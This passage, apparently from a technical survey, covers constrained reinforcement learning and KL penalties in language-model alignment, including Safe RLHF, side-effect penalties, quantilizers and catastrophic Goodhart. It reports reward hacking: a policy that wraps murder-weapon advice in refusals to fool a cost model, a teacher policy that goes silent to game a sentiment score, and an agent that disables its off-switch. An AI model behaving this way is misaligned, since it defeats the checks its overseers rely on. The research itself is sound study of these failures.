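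$$\lambda(t)=K_I\int_0^t g\,dt+K_P\,g+K_D\,\frac{dg}{dt}.$$

The second term responds to the current violation, and the third to how fast the violation is growing. When training settles at the limit, $g$ is zero and no longer changes, so both added terms vanish. They damp the oscillations but don't alter the conditions the solution must satisfy. They are therefore stabilizers, even though they act on the weight on harm. An engineer may tune $K_P$ and $K_D$ for smoothness alone.

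Smoothness still matters for safety, because a run that ends near the top of an oscillation produces a model that breaks the limit. Stooke and colleagues report that their controller greatly reduced violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They also cite an earlier comparison on those tasks in which simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO, so the advantage CPO showed in its own experiments may not hold generally.

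### Safe RLHF

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied these methods to language models. Their first constraint required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead.

Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and ranked pairs of answers by harmlessness. The cost model learned from both, so a score of 0 marks the boundary between harmless and harmful answers. The logistic function turns the score into a predicted probability that the answer is harmful, which is 50% at a score of 0 and 4.7% at −3.

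Separating helpfulness from harmlessness also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% on a single overall preference.

The team put Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, through three rounds of labeling and training. On a test set with many prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the model's answers harmful at the start and 2.45% at the end. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the team also wrote new attack prompts before the second and third rounds and retrained the cost model on the results.

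A comparison with fixed weights on harm tests the constraint more directly. The team tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. This is a little surprising, because a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same optimum if the KL penalty is also the same. The adjustable multiplier may have done better because it reached a weight between the tested values or because the weight changed at useful moments.

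One technical detail links the harm limit to the KL penalty. To keep the size of updates steady as λ changes, the algorithm divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, and it splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. Apart from clipping, the policy then maximizes

$$\frac{r-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Multiplying by 1 + λ gives a KL coefficient, relative to helpfulness, of β(1+λ)/2. At the published β of 0.1, this is 0.1 when λ = 1 and approaches 0.05 as λ approaches zero. So when the model becomes safe enough for λ, the weight on harm, to fall, the penalty for moving away from the reference model also weakens relative to helpfulness, even on prompts that have nothing to do with harm.

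### Newer methods for language models

Meeting a limit on average over the training data doesn't guarantee that the finished model will stay within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF and replaces the average with a condition that must hold with high probability. Stricter limits take more testing to confirm with the same confidence. The earlier 300-answer test would be just large enough for 95% confidence in a limit of 1%, but a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 answers, with none harmful.

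Other successors require less training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts DPO to the constrained problem because Safe RLHF has to train three models (for reward, cost and the policy). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward off against cost during generation.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed penalty but charge it only on the part of the cost above the limit:

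$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The guarantee holds because a policy that breaks the limit can beat the best feasible policy only if its extra reward exceeds the penalty. The violation therefore can't be larger than the range of possible rewards divided by λ. If rewards range from 0 to 3, a λ of 300 keeps the violation below 0.01. In the three-answer example, any fixed λ above 1.37 gives exactly 1% harmful answers, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty of 5 would suppress them almost entirely. But a large enough reward for the harmful answer can still push the policy over the limit, which happens at a λ of 5 once that reward passes 6.6. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice and don't calculate the range of rewards, so the guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to their experiments.

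They also criticize Safe RLHF's cost model. In one example, someone asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the reply suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, well into the unsafe range, apparently because of words such as "lockpick". Their own classifier scored it 0.05.

Their second, weaker criticism is that comparisons between answers outnumber the safety labels and can push a safe answer's score above zero. But in Dai and colleagues' loss, every comparison also includes a safety term for each of the two answers, so moving the highest-scoring safe answer back below zero always improves the fit. The lock example therefore suggests that the model has learned the wrong features, which better data might fix without a new loss.

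### Rare bad outputs

A failure that happens once in a million answers would occur a thousand times in a billion conversations. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that ordinary training struggles with such failures because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the policy samples one, which happens less often as the policy improves. A run that samples 500,000 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

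The KL penalty adds another obstacle, because the best policy under it gives some probability to every answer the reference model might produce. If a bad answer scores one point less than a good one and the reference model gives it 1% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.5 still gives it 0.14% of the time. Any policy that gives fewer bad answers scores worse on reward minus KL penalty, by β times its divergence from the best policy, according to the identity derived earlier.

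Lowering β would reduce the bad answers, but it would also keep the policy less close to the rest of the reference model's behavior. A team with a KL penalty therefore has to give up some return to get fewer bad outputs. The loss can be small. Eliminating the 0.14% lowers the return by about 0.0007 points, while cutting the harmful share from 13.6% to 1% in the three-answer example lowers it by 0.05. When failures are very rare, finding them is probably the harder problem.

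Zhao and colleagues train a second model to produce answers that earn little reward but that the policy might still give. Training then lowers the policy's probability of giving those answers. In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the team could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. With the new method, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, and average reward was almost the same for both methods. The new method made only half as many policy updates, because finding bad answers used half of its samples.

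### Penalties on side effects

Some penalties go by the name of regularizer even though their whole purpose is to express a value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were concerned with damage that a designer forgot to forbid, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment on its way to a goal. Nobody can list every such constraint in advance. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, instead penalizes actions that change what the agent could achieve under a set of other rewards:

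$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under the $i$-th other reward after taking action $a$, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a machine lowers the value of every goal that needs it, so the agent incurs a penalty even if no one mentioned machines. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner.

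Turner and colleagues call λ a regularization parameter, but they also say it loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the main reward might be. The penalty fails the fading test, because an agent trained with λ at zero for long enough has no reason to spare the crate. If λ is too large, the agent doesn't complete its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which removed every other opportunity and so incurred a penalty of λ. The net reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, and no agent with λ above 1 reached the goal.

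The choice of baseline is also a value judgment. A robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back on the belt if the penalty compares the world with one where the robot never acted. This incentive disappears if the penalty instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

A related method, *relative reachability*, penalizes only losses of reachability. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines the reachability of a state as the highest expected value of $\gamma^N$ that any policy can achieve, where $N is the number of steps needed to get there. With γ = 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.35, and one the agent can never return to has a reachability of zero. Turner and colleagues point out that penalizing only losses allows an agent to disable its own off-switch, since staying on increases what it can do,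 so they also penalize gains. The simplest version of their agent still failed the off-switch test because it compared only the next step. Disabling the switch incurred a penalty of 1, whereas comparison with an actual shutdown would have given 250.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turn this kind of penalty into a limit. Their system chooses among an AI agent's proposed actions while the agent is working. Several weaker overseers score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for the action and for a safe default. After each step, λ changes by $\eta(\ell-\alpha)$, where ℓ is the observed loss, between 0 and 1, and α is the violation rate the user will accept. With η = 1 and α = 0.05, a full violation raises λ by 0.95 and a safe action lowers it by 0.05.

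Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss converges to at most α whatever situations arise, as long as a high enough λ makes the system choose safe actions. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to their targets, so the agent committed about as many violations as it was allowed. This happens because every safe action makes the system slightly more permissive. The system can respond only after it detects a violation, so it is better suited to limiting frequent, minor harms than to preventing a single catastrophe.

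### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how hard an agent optimizes. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Jessica Taylor proposed ranking the actions in a trusted distribution, such as things a human might do, and choosing at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the trusted distribution, so if costs are never negative, the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of imitating the distribution.

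In the three-answer example, a quantilizer that uses the reference model as its trusted distribution still relies on the flawed reward model, which ranks the harmful answer first. It gives that answer 2% of the time at $q=0.5$, 10% at $q=0.1$ and 100% at $q=0.01$. Multiplying all rewards by ten would change the KL penalty's effect but not these figures, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking. Choosing $q$ is a value judgment about how many times the reference model's rate of harm is acceptable.

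*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, but raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices. Ten separate choices at $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as in the trusted distribution.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. In all three, the quantilizers beat agents that fully optimized the flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one. The quantilizer guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where imitation did somewhat better than quantilization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that weaker optimization of this kind is worth the lost performance,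 because it restricts good plans as well as bad ones.

### Who sets the limit, and what does it measure?

An explicit limit makes a value judgment visible but doesn't settle who should make it. Dai and colleagues list their thresholds of 0 and −3 in the same hyperparameter table as the learning rate. The research team also largely determined what counted as harm. About 200 people applied to label the data, and the 70 hired had to match the team's own answers at least 90% of the time. One of the 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so tightening the limit may also make a model avoid political discussion. Pandit and colleagues label any information that could help a wrongdoer as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. Two teams with the same $d$ can therefore limit their models quite differently.

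An average limit also permits concentrated harm. If 2% of prompts come from people in crisis, a policy could give harmful answers to half of them and to nobody else, and still meet a 1% cap. Training may favor this, because λ is the same for every prompt and harm will concentrate where it increases reward the most. A separate limit for each vulnerable group would help, if the team can identify the group's prompts.

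Unbounded cost scores create another loophole, since very harmless answers can offset very harmful ones. For example, a policy meets a limit of −3 on average cost if 95% of its answers score −4 and the other 5% score +16. Counting only costs above zero closes this loophole. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise treats each answer as safe only if its own cost is at most zero.

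The policy can learn to exploit the cost model, just as it can exploit a reward model. Safe RLHF's cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly, which leaves many errors the policy could exploit. After the first round of training, researchers asked the model for the ideal murder weapon. Its answer began and ended with a refusal but discussed suitable weapons in between. A cost model that relies on keywords is also likely to miss harmful advice that is worded innocently.

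The cost model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and the KL penalty helps keep the policy's answers in that range. An engineer who removes the penalty to speed up training could therefore weaken the limit on harm, even though $d$ and the measured cost stay the same.

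## When a stabilizer is relied on as a safeguard

Keeping the KL penalty to the reference model doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking. Many teams rely on it for this, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the reward model's scores should stay accurate near the policy whose samples it was trained on.

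Staying close to the reference model prevents harm only if the reference model is very unlikely to do the harmful thing and the reward model's errors are not too extreme. The divergence must also be small on the prompts that users send, and the code must apply the penalty correctly. Each of these conditions can fail while the penalty appears to be working.

### Closeness to an imitator

A reference model is usually trained to imitate people. In pretraining, it learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate contractors. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy can stay close to the reference model and still do a harmful thing that those contractors would never do.

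One reason is that KL divergences don't behave like distances, so two small divergences don't guarantee a small third one. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but an imitator takes it 1% of the time because its training data don't rule the action out. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and a policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it. But the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never does. Training the imitator reduces the first divergence and the KL penalty limits the second, but neither controls the divergence from the policy to the person.

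Their main theorem is about how much a policy can gain from the imitator's uncertainty. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person's behavior. The imitator gives each program an initial weight, which halves with each extra bit of length, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Now take some simple event that has never happened before. For every program that fits the person's past behavior, there is another that behaves identically until the event and maximizes reward afterward. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best policy. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other. The imitator must therefore give at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight to maximizing reward after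 the event, which means that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\le \Delta\ln 2$$

for a policy π that does so. If Δ is 30 bits, for example, a budget of 21 nats is enough for the rest of the agent's life. The policy pays once for switching to the new behavior and almost nothing for continuing it.

This bound doesn't depend on how careful the person is. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has never occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A much larger dataset therefore justifies hardly any increase in the KL budget. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

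The theorem shows that a KL limit can fail to prevent near-maximal reward. Whether that is dangerous depends on a further assumption, that getting so much reward requires something like taking control of the reward signal.

Replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance* would weaken the safeguard. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Moving 1% of probability counts the same toward the limit whether it goes to an action the reference policy often takes or to one it never takes. A policy therefore gets the most reward by moving as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-reward actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation. A limit of 0.01 would allow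 a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the reference policy never took it, whereas any finite KL limit would rule that action out.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning finds behavior of this kind. They had Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model, write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and used PPO to train the teacher's side. The reward was the sentiment of each student reply, scored from 0 to 1 by a classifier. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because either the reward outweighed it once the agent found a good strategy, or the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the policy so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

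With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, because once a conversation contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher gave empty replies less reliably.

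GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the trained teacher to the untrained one in only 15.3% of comparisons at 10 nats and 11.3% at 20. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total divergence budget left empty replies about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token fell. A low average per token is therefore not reassuring if the total is large enough to allow a switch in behavior.

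The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can adopt a simple behavior that still has some probability under the reference model, even if people would almost never behave that way. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are generally simple. The reference was also a raw pretrained model. Using one fine-tuned on good teaching might greatly increase the penalty for silence, though that model would still only be imitating teachers.

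They propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis about the person. Suppose one hypothesis has the person staying silent 10% of the time and another has the person always speaking. The pessimistic imitator gives silence a probability of zero and speech 90%, and asks a human for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator well for a large language model, and the agent needs a human available to answer its requests for help.

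### Rare answers with enormous scores

Even a reference model that almost never misbehaves may not be a sufficient safeguard if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. It calls the error *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a given error size falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as that size grows.

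For example, suppose a flaw gives some worthless answers a score of $t$ points, and the reference model produces such an answer with probability $1/t^3$. A policy could produce it with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behave exactly like the reference model. That adds about 10 points to the average proxy reward whatever $t$ is, but the divergence depends heavily on $t$:

| Score of the worthless answer | Frequency in reference model | Frequency in policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
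|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.2 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats |

In the last row, the policy is almost indistinguishable from the reference model, so its true reward is practically the same too. The proxy gain has no ceiling. Giving the million-point answer once in 1,000 tries adds 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.03 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same is possible for any heavy-tailed reward. They call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

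With exponential tails, the policy could not reduce the KL divergence needed for a gain by choosing rarer, more extreme answers. If the reference model gave the $t$-point answer with probability $e^{-t}$, the same 10-point gain would require 9.7 nats at $t=100$ and approach 10 nats as $t$ grew.

Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because with a heavy-tailed reward the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β. This means that for any policy, another scores higher on reward minus penalty, so the objective has no best policy.

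Kwa and colleagues expect an adaptive controller with a KL target to be vulnerable as well. At a fixed divergence, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making its hacks rarer but more extreme, and it gains little from keeping its other answers good. The argument is informal, and they note that the outcome of real training depends on which policies the optimizer finds.

One possible repair is a different divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting a *Rényi divergence*, which for order 2 is

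$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\ln\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

Squaring the policy's probability heavily penalizes very rare answers, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers prove that a Rényi limit keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, it also kept the proxy closer to a trusted reward than a KL limit did, though in one set of tests they had artificially made the rewards heavy-tailed.

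### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and another 16,000 strings written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly like bell curves, which have light tails. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify.

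Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points but diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, because Llama would almost never generate that string.

These results are decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart doesn't affect these two models under ordinary sampling. They don't rule out an exploit with a smaller KL penalty, since the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. The tests also measured the whole reward rather than the error alone, though a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual.

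Bounding the reward removes this problem, so a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 can't produce it. But bounds can create other errors. If developers clip a stock-trading agent's reward, training penalizes a billion-dollar loss no more than a thousand-dollar one. A bounded reward can also still be wrong, as in the three-answer example, where scores of 1, 2 and 3 were enough to make a harmful answer dominate at low β.

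### From a KL divergence to an unsafe rate

A team that measures a small KL divergence might want to convert it into a guarantee about harm. Latif and colleagues give a simple bound. If the average divergence is κ nats per answer, the share of answers that a judge labels unsafe can differ from the reference model's share by at most

$$\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and 2 nats or more allows any change. Ziegler and colleagues' KL targets of 6 and 10 nats were far too large for the bound to be useful.

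The bound is loose for rare harms. If the reference model's unsafe rate $q$ is known, the policy's rate $p$ must also satisfy

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le\kappa ,$$

because grouping answers into safe and unsafe can't increase a KL divergence. For a reference model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time, the two bounds are:

| KL divergence per answer | Highest unsafe rate by the simple bound | Highest unsafe rate by the sharper bound |
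|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 11% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 nats | 51% | 22% |
| 2 nats | 100% | 58% |
| 4.6 nats | 100% | 100% |

Even the sharper bound allows the unsafe rate to more than triple at a divergence that most teams would consider tiny.

Either bound is easy to misapply because training software often logs the divergence per token, while the bounds apply to the divergence per answer. In one of Latif and colleagues' experiments, a GRPO run with a KL penalty, the logged value stayed below about 0.0019 per token. With that number, the simple bound would give a change of at most 3 points. But the answers averaged between 750 and 800 tokens, so the divergence per answer could have been about 1.5 nats, which allows a change of about 85 points. This conversion is approximate because the run sampled its answers at a lower temperature than the one used to compute the log-probabilities.

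The bound also holds only for the prompts and context used to measure the divergence. In this GRPO run, the team computed the KL penalty only with the safety prompt present, then removed that prompt for testing, so the penalty placed no limit on the model's behavior in the test.

In this case, the unsafe rate barely moved, from 15.4% before training to 15.3% after. But the share of mathematics problems solved fell from 93% to 88%, partly because more answers never reached a conclusion. That drop is only 10 problems out of 200, so it could be chance. It is still a useful warning, because the training prompts included no mathematics test, so the penalty could not have kept the model's behavior on one from changing.

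Some changes to the weights hardly affect answers to the training prompts, so they add little to the measured divergence, but they may greatly affect answers to other prompts. A KL penalty computed on mathematics questions could stay near zero while the model's answers to people asking about self-harm change completely.

The bound limits improvement as much as deterioration. If a reference model gives unsafe answers 15% of the time on a set of prompts, a policy kept within 0.0002 nats of it on those prompts would still give unsafe answers at least 14% of the time.

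### When the penalty's gradient is wrong

A KL penalty can also fail because of how the code calculates it. Training software estimates the divergence from sampled answers, usually with one of two formulas for each token:

$$K_1=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad K_3=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1+\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} .$$

Both estimators give the correct value on average when the samples come from the current policy. Developers often prefer $K_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less. They then subtract the estimate from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, or add it to the loss, as in GRPO.

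An accurate estimate of the divergence can have an inaccurate gradient. When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates the formula but doesn't account for how changing the weights changes which answers the policy samples. With $K_1$, the reference model's term is constant and drops out, which leaves only $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$. Its average over sampled answers is zero, by the same identity that keeps a reward baseline from biasing the gradient. The penalty therefore adds noise but doesn't, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model at any β.

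*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The third column below adds the average gradient on the policy's log-odds in a small example, where the policy splits its probability 90/10 between two answers and the reference model splits it 50/50. The correct pull toward the reference model in this example is 0.20.

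| Configuration | Is the gradient correct on average? | Pull in the 90/10 example | Training outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Yes | 0.20 toward the reference model | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | No, it is zero | None | Unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | No | 0.20 away from the reference model | Collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | No | 0.40 toward the reference model | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, Llama became unstable at three of the four values of β, and Qwen at some of them. With $K_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every value. One reason may be that, as in the example, a penalty that pushes the policy away from the reference model grows as the policy moves.

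Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, tested $K_1$ in the loss on a smaller mathematics model with β = 0.5. This is a very strong penalty by the standards of published recipes, but the training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no KL penalty.

A team could easily overlook this mistake, because the logged divergence would be accurate ($K_1$ is a good estimate of it) and the configuration file would show a large β. Benchmark scores might not reveal the problem either. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, performance fell as a working penalty got stronger, so a penalty that does nothing can look like a well-chosen one. The clearest sign would be that raising β does not lower the divergence.

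### A weaker penalty in GRPO

Putting $K_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, is stable but gives a different kind of protection. Shah and colleagues show that its average gradient matches that of the token-level KL divergence in the reverse order, from the reference model to the policy. This order mainly penalizes the policy for dropping answers that the reference model gives. It penalizes the policy much less for adding answers that the reference model rarely gives.

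Liu and colleagues explain the difference by the weight each penalty places on a sampled answer. With $K_1$ in the reward, the weight is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, so it keeps growing as the answer becomes more likely. With $K_3$ in the loss, the weight is $1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which never exceeds 1. For an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely, the weights are 6.9 and 0.999.

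This can make a large difference to the final policy. Suppose a reference model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and a flawed reward model scores it one point above the only alternative. At β = 0.5, the correct KL penalty leads to a policy that gives the harmful answer 6.9% of the time. For $K_3$ in the loss, the average update is zero when

$$p(1-p)=\beta\,(p-0.01),$$

where $p$ is the harmful answer's probability. The solution is 51%. The earlier formula for the optimal policy therefore doesn't describe what GRPO's penalty allows, and a value of β that worked in a PPO recipe may protect much less in a GRPO recipe.

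One simple correction is to subtract $K_1$ from the reward, which gives the right gradient when the samples come from the current policy. Liu and colleagues prove that adding half the squared log-ratio to the loss does so too, and in their experiment this kept the policy closer to the reference model than $K_3$ did. Shah and colleagues found that $K_1$ in the reward gave better results than $K_3$ in the loss, with Qwen's scores at β = 0.05 being 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training data.

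Reusing old samples introduces another error if the code doesn't reweight a penalty in the loss to account for how the policy has changed. Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly leave this reweighting out. Shah and colleagues still found that $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss could stabilize highly asynchronous training, in which the samples come from much older policies. A KL penalty can therefore stabilize training well even when its gradient is wrong. Neither team measured harmful answers, so the effect of these choices on safety is inferred from the mathematics.

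### When the penalty does help

The best reply is that a KL penalty was never meant to work with every reward and reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true reward rises without bound as β falls if the reward's error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

An example with normal distributions shows why. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent, each with a variance of 1 across the reference model's answers. Under the optimal policy, both averages rise by 1/β. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward therefore rises by 4 points, with a KL divergence of 4 nats from the reference model. Only 2 of those points are real, but the policy still improves.

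This is a slightly odd defense of the penalty, though, because in this case weakening it always raises the true reward. The penalty is more useful when the proxy is accurate near the reference model and gets worse farther away, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves. Kwa and colleagues infer from those curves that the independence condition fails in practice, because the true reward falls, which wouldn't happen if the errors were independent and light-tailed.

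Selecting for high reward-model scores can fail to improve answers even if the model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its scores for average answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 6 is far more likely to be an average answer with a lucky error than an excellent one. As a policy selects for higher and higher scores, the average quality of its answers returns to 0.

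The quality of the reference model matters just as much. When a program checks the answers, correct solutions and hacks that merely exploit the checker earn the same reward, so the KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between them. If the reference model solves a problem correctly 20% of the time and exploits the checker 5% of the time, one in five accepted answers will be a hack at any β. Keeping that ratio helps only if training would otherwise drift toward hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) includes a case in which training reduced hacking on its own, and raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

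A small divergence guarantees a low rate of bad behavior if the reference model seldom shows that behavior. By the sharper bound above, a divergence of 0.02 nats keeps the policy's rate below about 0.6% if the reference model's rate is 0.01%, and below 3.6% if it is 1%. This guarantee doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even with heavy-tailed errors. But it covers only the kinds of prompts on which the team measured the divergence, and a divergence this small may leave the policy little room to learn anything useful.

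At larger divergences, the penalty for moving away from the reference model restricts good and bad changes alike. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as controlling how far a policy moves but not in which direction. In that paper's summarization experiments, raising the penalty's weight, β, kept the policy closer to the reference model but also limited exploration. A method that suppressed only updates based on unreliable reward scores reached a higher peak true reward at a moderate divergence.

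Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no regularizer that relies on the training record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of solution and only one is correct. The samples, rewards and gradients are the same whichever kind is correct, so an update that reduces hacks in one case reduces correct answers in the other. The team therefore had someone label a sample of the accepted answers as correct or incorrect, and a correction based on those labels reduced hacks while increasing correct answers. An explicit cost limit needs the same kind of outside information, because people have to label harmful answers before a cost model can learn to recognize them.

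## When a term that protects behavior is removed as a convenience

Many developers now train reasoning models and agents without a KL penalty to the reference model, mostly for practical reasons. The penalty slows learning, and computing it means running a second model on every answer. Although the penalty is an unreliable guard against reward hacking, it may also have been preserving behavior that nobody was measuring, and a reward curve can't show whether that behavior has been lost.

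### How the penalty left many recipes

In March 2025, *DAPO* explained in a few sentences why it dropped the KL penalty. It argued that RLHF is meant to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its start anyway, so "this restriction is not necessary." This is a good argument that the penalty gets in the way of learning, but it doesn't show that nothing depended on the penalty. Probably little depended on it in *DAPO*'s setting, because training started from a raw pretrained model, which had few trained habits to lose, and the reward only checked whether the final answer was the right integer, apart from a penalty on excessive length. The recipe scored 50% on AIME 2024, against 47% for DeepSeek's recipe on the same model, but the published comparison measures the gains from five other changes, not from dropping the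 KL penalty.

In his lecture, Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In 2025, some developers, including a Kimi team, still kept a KL penalty for stability.

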